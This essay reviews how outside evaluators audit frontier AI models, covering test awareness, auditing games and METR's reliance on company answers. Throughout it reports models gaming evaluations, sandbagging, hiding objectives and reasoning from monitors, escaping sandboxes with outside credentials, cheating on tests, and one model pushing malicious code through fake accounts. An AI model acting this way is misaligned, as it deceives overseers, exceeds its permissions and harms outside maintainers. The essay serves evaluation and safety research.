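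In an invented example, a trained model suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the rest. Its measured rate of covert action is therefore 0.4%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there is 4%, ten times the measured figure. Most of the apparent reduction from the original 13% would still be real, if that 13% was accurate, but an outsider who relied on the 0.4% would badly underestimate the remaining risk.

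### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successors

The same question arose that month with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found that signals associated with fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such signals, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

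Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt argued in October 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 was gaming alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and that training on similar material had probably caused this. If a developer repeatedly puts a model in contrived situations that tempt it to misbehave, and rewards good conduct, the model can earn the reward by becoming more honest or by learning to recognise such situations. Either improves its scores on later tests of this kind, including those that outsiders write. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested made its results harder to interpret, but did not think this awareness explained all of the improvement.

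The suppression experiment partly supports both sides. It shows that recognising a test improved the model's conduct, as Pan and Greenblatt maintained, but not which part of the training produced the recognition. A more capable model may also notice more inconsistencies in an artificial scenario even if it never trained on one.

When Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it saw so much awareness of being tested that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the same model and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

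In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Low misconduct and frequent suspicion in Mythos 5.2

Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

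Outside testers at UK AISI saw the same suspicion in a pre-release version of the model, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

If awareness changes behaviour, a figure that high leaves an evaluator with little usable evidence. Suppose she runs 1,000 tests and sees no misconduct. If all of them are informative about real use, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. If the model suspects a test in 960 of them and only the other 40 are informative, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. This is the most pessimistic reading, because a model may mention that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

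Anthropic's own measure of awareness gives a lower figure because it counts only awareness of a test that was connected to a concrete choice the model made. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means there was such a connection. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%, according to the blogger cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

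These figures give some reason to doubt that awareness explains most of the fall in sandbox misconduct. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score, 35% and 36%, but their misconduct rates were 21% and 3.3%. If the scores from the audit transcripts are a fair guide to awareness in the sandbox, something other than the amount of awareness must account for much of that gap. But the two tests use different scenarios, so the scores may not be a fair guide. The same amount of awareness may also affect two models differently.

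cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. A score of 6 shows that awareness affected a choice, but not what the model would have chosen without it. What matters for an evaluator is whether the model acts the same way whatever it believes about being tested. A model that always recognises a test and never changes its conduct is easy to evaluate, whereas one that rarely recognises a test may be dangerous if it behaves badly whenever it doesn't.

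The developer and an outside evaluator have already disagreed on this question. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise that AISI had left connected to the internet. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

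Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. But they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Inside and outside testers can therefore agree on the measured results and still disagree about how far to trust a newer model.

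### When models behave better outside the test

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it is being tested or scored. Models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that it happens partly because of what the model thinks the test measures. For example, a model that thinks a blocked path is a puzzle to solve may ignore a warning that it would obey in a customer's system.

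OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help predict which of two models will misbehave more, even if it is a poor guide to how often either will. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe enough needs to know the rate of misbehaviour, but a developer comparing two training runs can often manage with the ranking. This may be one reason developers keep using tests that their models recognise as tests.

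OpenAI builds many of its fixed tests around faults it has already found and uses them to track later models. This is a sensible way to prevent old faults from returning, but like the original method in the fault example, it is best at finding what someone has found before. OpenAI adds that scenarios that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It therefore supplements the fixed tests with observations from real use and with AI agents that try to provoke misconduct.

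AISI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so. But AISI cautions that its tests cover only a limited number of scenarios and that models may recognise them as tests. Both limits most affect clean results like the one for Opus 4.7.

### Has training hidden the evidence?

Penalising a model for whatever the developer's monitor flags may remove the signs of misconduct without removing the misconduct. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes respond to such penalties by learning to cheat more cleverly.

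METR addresses this possibility in its recommendations on what developers should disclose. It proposes that developers work with it to produce and share evidence on how much AI is speeding up their own research, whether their internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how well aligned those agents are. To assess alignment, METR would analyse the developer's internal incidents and consider whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

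The second part is necessary because a drop in the number of recorded incidents can have two explanations. Suppose a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning flags 40 deceptive acts a month, and after a change in training it flags four. The agent may now deceive people a tenth as often, or it may deceive them as often as before but no longer mention it in its reasoning.

A second source of evidence that the developer has never used in training could help to separate these explanations. If records of the files and accounts the agent touched also show a tenfold fall, the improvement is probably real. If they show almost no change, the training has mainly affected what the monitor detects. In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, the records are valuable because what is hard to detect with the monitor may not be hard to detect in the records. They lose that value once the developer also trains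 against them.

Outsiders also need to know which signals the developer used in training, and they can't learn this by testing the finished model. For example, developers generally try not to reward or punish a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), so that it remains a reliable guide to what the model is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents in which Anthropic failed to keep this reasoning separate from the training signals. For Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to keep them separate.

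An evaluator who read Opus 4's reasoning and found nothing suspicious could not have discovered the error from the transcripts. The error makes the absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything.

Reasoning may be becoming a weaker guide even without such mistakes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release model tests to track the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned of the problem in May 2026.

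Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy models, suggests measuring how well a model could evade an assessment before deciding how much to trust the result. This includes measuring the model's ability to notice a test, work out what a monitor looks for, act covertly and control what appears in its reasoning. The approach resembles an auditor's test of controls, but a model that can evade the main assessment might also deliberately underperform when someone measures its ability to evade, a problem that auditors mostly don't face.

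Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training the current models received, and the results of its alignment assessment. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, when Mythos 5.2 appeared, Anthropic treated the alignment assessment as weaker support than before but kept its conclusion because it considered the other arguments sufficient.

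The conclusion may well be right, and thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low. But he worries that presenting each model as a small change from the last could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being credible. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic more as the alignment assessment weakens, because they can repeat at least some of that assessment, while the other three grounds rest largely on the company's experience and its knowledge of its own training.

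### What outsiders gain from internal findings

Internal testing can help outsiders when the developer shares what it found. A risk report made the errors in Opus 4's training public, and Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying them. Anthropic's readings of its models' internal activity were detailed enough for cheema, an outsider with no access to the model, to identify what was missing from the company's analysis. METR (2026) drew on incidents that companies had reported to it privately and on the companies' own red-teaming to assess the risk from agents, and gave little weight to tests of how models tend to behave in artificial settings.

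Outside testers can also give information to the developer. After the incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic examined the nine transcripts from AISI's exercise while AISI did its own analysis, so two groups with different knowledge of the model could look for causes in the same evidence.

In the fault example, outsiders would have found 45.5% of the faults in the untested model. After the developer has removed all the easy faults, they find 5% of the nine that remain. If the developer shares its log of findings, and knowing where to look raises their chance of finding each hard fault to 30%, they find 30%, which is much better but still below 45.5%. To reverse the decline in detection, the log has to make hard faults about nine times as likely to be found.

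The log also has to give information about the faults that remain. A list of repaired easy faults may reveal little about hard ones of a different kind. A record of unexplained incidents, failed repairs and abandoned investigations is likely to be more useful, but also more embarrassing to the developer.

None of the studies described here varied the amount of internal testing and then measured how much outsiders detected. For AI, the idea that detection first falls and later rises as internal checking improves is therefore an inference from the fault arithmetic and the audit games. Comparing successive Claude models can't isolate the effect of internal testing either, because the model's abilities, training and suspicion of tests all changed between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

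A direct experiment would start with several copies of one model containing the same planted faults. A team acting as the developer would spend a different amount of effort finding and training away faults in each copy. Outside teams, some with the internal log and some without, would then search the copies without knowing how much work each had received. The experimenters would have to confirm separately which planted faults were gone, or they would count faults that training had only hidden as removed. If the share of surviving faults found fell steadily with developer effort for teams without the log, but eventually rose for teams with it, that would be evidence for the curve and for the log as the cause of the recovery.

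## Blind auditing experiments and what inside information adds

When an outside evaluator finds nothing wrong with a model, she usually can't tell whether she missed something. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden property and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. By varying what the second team can see, researchers can also measure how much inside information helps.

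### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films, so it recommended films nobody had asked about. It also learned to conceal its objective of exploiting these flaws.

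Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer can, and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that a person can try to interpret.

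Only one team lacked inside access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The comparison also can't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, because the three successful teams had both.

Unlike people, AI agents can replay an auditing game after the answer is known. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent with chat access, interpretability tools and a search of the training data that found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and data search were key to finding the objective, which supports the result from human auditors. But Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do less well on other models.

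In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a publicly available model to have the same objective. Two unusual prompting methods had revealed something about the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but almost never worked on the replica. A sparse autoencoder did find a feature that activated when the replica exploited a reward model's flaws. Nobody ran a blind game on the replica, so it is unclear whether this feature would have led a team to the objective.

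### How much each kind of access adds

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the value of different kinds of access separately in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their auditor is an AI agent whose task is to decide, for a company that lets customers retrain its models, whether a customer has made a model harmful. They tested it on eight harmful models and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at two false-alarm rates.

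| What the auditor could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after retraining | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, plus a harm test it could adapt to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

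Auditors detect little by questioning the models alone because many of the models misbehave only when a prompt has a particular form. An auditor can learn which form to try from the training data. Combining questions with the data worked no better than using the data alone, but adding a test that the auditor could adapt to the data roughly doubled detection at the stricter threshold. As with a company's log of overridden approvals, inside information helps most when outsiders can use it to target their own tests.

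The drop to 4.2% is probably less important than it looks. Only 100 audits were of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows one false alarm, and a few high scores on harmless models can change the result drastically. The figures at a 5% false-alarm rate are less sensitive to this.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem by including models with no hidden behavior. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and a blue team had to identify which ones. Most members of both teams worked at UK AISI.

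The blue team had the models' weights and test transcripts but didn't know how the red team had trained the models. It also wasn't allowed to work out which original models they came from, because comparing each model with its original could have exposed a suspicious fall in performance. It could compare them only with a small model it knew to be honest.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train them. The table shows its verdicts.

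| Model | Truth | Verdict without training access | Verdict with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | Honest | Sandbagging |
| Oak | Sandbags on one cybersecurity test | Sandbagging | Honest |
| Baobab | Honest | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |
| Maple | Honest | Sandbagging | Honest |
| Yew | Honest | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would get two or three right on average. It missed one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

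Reading transcripts and trying different prompts misled the team most. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, while harmless quirks made the honest models look suspicious. Some prompts also improved the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. Probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless quirks in other models, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them.

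Training worked best for detecting whether a model was holding back. The team trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem and measured how much its score on the test improved. Cedar improved sharply on several tests, which revealed that it had been holding back. But Baobab, which had not been, also improved by 10 percentage points on a science test.

Training also led the team to abandon its correct verdict on Oak. The team trained Oak on examples from other tests, saw no improvement on the cybersecurity test, and decided that Oak was honest. It never had time to train Oak on the cybersecurity test itself. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points, which showed that training was a powerful method but the team had applied it to the wrong tasks.

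Knowing the original models would have settled at least one case. Yew was a copy of the small honest model that the team was using for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected more from a model of its apparent size and took its ordinary failures as evidence of sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. If the same training also improves an honest model, that doesn't matter for removal. They recommend that developers look into training models this way before testing them for dangerous abilities. They also call for better probes as a second line of defence, and for research on open-ended tasks, where a perfect answer is hard to write.

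An evaluator who follows this advice gets a better measurement without having to accuse anyone. But she does not learn whether the model was holding back. That matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out. The paper also says that the promising methods need deeper access than external evaluators often get.

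The error rates from this game are very rough, since they come from one team and five models. The team did better in an easier trial game with five other models. It caught one of two sandbaggers, had some suspicion of the other and accused no honest model.

### What the 2026 experiments change

Later experiments support the value of training data, but their results on access to weights are more mixed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and gave an AI agent a different set of tools in each round. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% using only queries to the model. A second AI system wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models but not others, and one kind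 lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

Part of the explanation is that the agent often failed to use good evidence. It underused some tools, and with others it could not tell useful output from noise. Models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. The model in the game by Marks and colleagues had learned from such documents, so interpretability tools may have looked more useful there than they would be elsewhere.

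Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician in harmful ways, but only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could only query the models tried five methods and never detected the loyalty without knowing who the politician was, even when they knew the circumstances that triggered it. Once they knew the name, the most successful method detected it in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

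Lamerton and Roger also had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each set of training data. When one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations the monitor rated most worrying were ones that taught it. When the share was one in 32, one of the top three was. These are small numbers, but an investigator can learn what to look for from a single such conversation.

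An experiment at Anthropic had a much better result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who normally works on Anthropic's audits, helped by an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their aim, and some stated it openly in their reasoning. The result therefore shows that the audit can catch a saboteur that makes little effort to hide, but it is little evidence of whether the audit would catch one that hides carefully.

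Queries alone can be enough to find flaws in a simple model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which had access only to the models' predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Access to the weights barely improved its description of how two unaltered models worked. These models take 25 inputs and can't recognise an audit, so an auditor can systematically try different values. An auditor can't cover every possible prompt to a language model this way. Astra also made errors with the simple models. Of the problems it reported that a program could check, 15% were not in the model.

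Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector that catches a fixed planted fault can miss one adapted to evade it. Their probes also flagged 99% of examples from models they had retrained harmlessly, because the probes had learned to detect retraining instead of sandbagging.

### What an outsider can verify

In these games, the inside information was genuine. A real evaluator has to ask how much of it she can check for herself.

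| Inside information | What she can check | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves and whether it matches the released one | How the developer trained it |
| Training data | What the files contain | That no files are missing |
| Logs and transcripts | Whether they support the reported result | That no runs are missing, unless separate computing records confirm it |
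| Summary of findings | Whether it is consistent with itself | That it reflects the underlying evidence |
| Written assurance | Very little without supporting records | Almost everything |

Weights are the easiest to verify, because the evaluator can run the model and see what it does. Training data is more useful in several experiments, but a developer can leave part of it out. If a dishonest developer removed the one conversation in 32 that taught the secret loyalty, the monitor would find nothing in the rest. The evaluator would then have to rely on querying the model, which worked in at most one attempt in 30 on the models trained with diluted data, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. To detect such an omission, the evaluator could compare the files with a digital fingerprint that the developer recorded when training began, or with separate records of how much data the training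 run used.

A summary can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the automated agent's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of averages. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An outsider who received only the report would have missed both.

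Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is no substitute for inside information. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including some from the game by Taylor and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to sandbag, falsely incriminated itself on three of the questions, and a smaller Llama model did so on six.

Some inside material makes an evaluator's own tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code that a model works with in real use. The auditor's score on a measure of how closely its tests resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic tests had produced similar results. Such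 material matters more for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

### From planted faults to a developer's misreporting

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer, but planted faults may differ from natural ones. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. AI agents had to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Predicting these changes is a different task from finding a hidden objective, but the result is another reason not to assume that interpretability tools will be as useful on real models as they were in the first game.

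Real sandbaggers could be easier or harder to detect than the ones in this experiment. Taylor and colleagues think that theirs may be harder to detect than a model that has to reason about when to underperform, since that model's written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging. But a real sandbagger might resist the training that exposed Cedar. The researchers regard their set-up as closest to the case of a malicious developer who trains a model to fool evaluators.

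Players also know that hidden faults are likely, whereas a real evaluator may examine many models that have none. Suppose one model in 100 is harmful and an auditor has the full set of tools tested by Egler and colleagues, which detects 56.2% of harmful models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 models, she flags 56 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the models she flags are harmless. With questions alone, she flags only one or two harmful models and still flags 99 harmless ones. Better access makes a flag far more informative, but she still needs more evidence before accusing a developer.

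These games differ from real misreporting mainly in that the red teams hid things only in models. They did not falsify logs, withhold files or give auditors misleading answers. The measured benefit of inside information therefore applies to an honest developer with a faulty model, and probably overstates the benefit when a developer controls the evidence and wants to deceive. Some misreports also leave no trace in the model. If a developer publishes only its best score, as in the leaderboard example, auditors can't find the other scores in the model's weights or training data.

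## METR's reliance on AI companies' answers, 2025 to 2026

AI evaluators need some facts that only the company knows, such as what it rewarded during training or whether its staff can get better work out of a model than outsiders can. In 2025, METR, which measures what AI agents can do without human help, began asking OpenAI about such facts in a written checklist. METR had more access in later assessments but still relied on what companies told it.

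### The GPT-5 checklist

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5, or slightly more capable models, could lead to a catastrophic loss of human control. METR considered three main routes. AI might speed up AI research more than tenfold, AI systems might obtain and defend the resources to run independently of people, or a model might sabotage work at the company developing it.

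METR's main measurement is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR thought that, without a sharp break in the trend, a tenfold research speed-up and AI systems running independently were both very unlikely. But a low figure is reassuring only if the model was doing its best and METR knew how to get the best from it.

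METR couldn't establish either from the test alone, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". The answers covered the abilities OpenAI expected the model to have, the pressures training had put on it, techniques for improving its performance, and the tools and access it had. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements, and its monitoring of the model's reasoning, were not misleading. A false answer would not have changed the measured figure of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it would have removed part of the reason for believing it.

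METR removed some of the checklist's details and wording from its public report, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato, who works at METR, listed these redactions on the forum LessWrong and said that none affected the conclusions or tone. The redactions still make it harder for readers to judge how much OpenAI promised, since saying that it did not train the model to hide its reasoning would be a stronger assurance than saying that it did not intend to do so.

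OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 report for confidentiality and accuracy before METR published it. The company's sample contract terms require assessors to get written approval before publishing and treat even the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. Sato thought this kind of review was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

### What OpenAI affirmed

Three months later, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. The first two columns of the table condense that summary, and the last lists what might expose a false answer.

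| What METR assumed | What OpenAI affirmed | What might expose a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide relevant information | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training records, or users finding unexpected abilities |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its abilities fitted the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning harder to monitor | Internal forecasts and test results |
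| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's evidence | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Internal results, or outsiders finding a better technique |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence or security | It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and people oversaw any security-critical use | Access logs or staff |
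| METR's forecast used reasonable assumptions | It supplied confidential information | The same information, seen by someone free to discuss it |

METR stated that it had not independently verified the companies' answers and had assumed they were true. An auditor who relies on a company's controls has to test them first, so METR took more on trust than an auditor is allowed to.

METR looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, using automated monitoring and human review, and found none. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. But if training had taught the model to leave plans to sandbag out of its reasoning, the transcripts would have looked the same. The evidence from the transcripts therefore depended on OpenAI's answer about training being true.

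The answers also supported METR's forecast. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It regarded anything below 20 hours as too short for a tenfold research speed-up or for AI systems to run independently. METR did not assess sabotage in general this time. To allow for stronger models inside OpenAI, it assumed that the company might have had similar abilities 60 days before release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI gave it any information, and the confidential information it later received made it more confident in the 20-hour limit.

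If the time horizon doubles every four months, an internal lead at OpenAI a little over two months longer than METR assumed would have pushed the projection past 20 hours. Tests of the released model would not have revealed the longer lead, because they don't measure how long OpenAI had the model's capabilities before releasing it.

METR needed OpenAI to tell it whether the model it was testing worked properly. On November 12, a week before release, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it had been using and that it should ideally rerun its tests. Without this warning, METR might have published results from a faulty set-up unless it noticed something odd in them.

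### Reviewing the method for gpt-oss

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) confirms that METR was also among the outsiders who commented on OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss. The reviewers received records of the models' test attempts and details of how OpenAI had retrained the models to find the worst case. OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

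This review was closer to an auditor's reliance on internal work than the GPT-5 checklist was, because a group with enough computing power and expertise could have repeated the retraining. METR had no way to test the matters covered by the checklist. The reviewers could see whether OpenAI's method was weak or its scoring doubtful, but they couldn't rule out that OpenAI had left a more dangerous run out of the records.

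If OpenAI had understated the worst-case risk, it might have released models that it should have kept back. Outsiders could have discovered the error, because anyone can download gpt-oss and try the retraining. That makes a false result easier to expose than a false statement about how OpenAI trained GPT-5. But outsiders could expose it only after release, when OpenAI could no longer recall the downloaded copies.

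### Four companies and one questionnaire

In February 2026, METR began assessing whole companies instead of single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going when people tried to stop it.

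Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR used a questionnaire in this process. METR then wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

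METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The table, drawn from METR's *Progress Report March-June 2026*, separates the evidence METR gathered from what the companies told it.

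| Question | Evidence METR gathered | Information from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges | How staff used agents |
| Would they try to cause harm? | Cheating in METR's own tests | Private incident reports, incentives in training and internal red-teaming |
| Could they get past the safeguards? | Tests without written reasoning, experiments on misleading reasoning and one researcher's attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitors from inside | Model architecture, statements about training and descriptions of monitoring |

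METR could observe most of the evidence for the alarming part of its conclusion. In its tests, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, and it caught some agents cheating. The full report documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some came from public documents or METR's own tests, and others from private company reports. Companies had little reason to invent damaging incidents, so if they answered falsely, they more likely left incidents out.

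METR's reassuring conclusion that monitoring was likely to work depended more on company statements. METR reasoned that the models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. The companies supplied information about architecture which implied that their best models could not reason at length without writing it out. METR could partly check this by measuring how much worse the models did without written reasoning. The check was only partial because, although a good result would have contradicted the companies, a model that did badly might have been holding back. However, METR found that agents were much weaker at stealth than at engineering.

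The companies also said that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. This could be true even if a company had done so by accident, as Anthropic did when its training signals reached the written reasoning of some of its models. METR would have needed the training records and someone to check them to find such a mistake.

METR also had to trust that each company had submitted its most capable model. If a company had withheld a much stronger model, METR's tests would have understated what agents inside that company could do. Only the company's staff would have known, although outsiders might have become suspicious if a far better model appeared soon afterwards.

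### The right to leave or redact

The companies had no right to approve the public Frontier Risk Report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. However, a company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. It could therefore read an unfavourable private report and then leave. The public report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

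Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies, METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

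METR stood by its conclusions, and these choices are not evidence that the conclusions were wrong. But the choices make it hard to interpret what the report leaves out. If the report mentions no weakness in a company's monitoring, METR may have found none, or it may have found one that it considered too minor to dispute with the company.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's next assessment of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared on June 26, 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to its unedited reasoning, along with guidance on running it in OpenAI's own coding software. OpenAI also updated its answers to key claims from the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire. METR could therefore build on the earlier answers, but it also carried forward any mistake OpenAI had not corrected.

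METR's own test gave no clear result because the model cheated so often, and the estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests.

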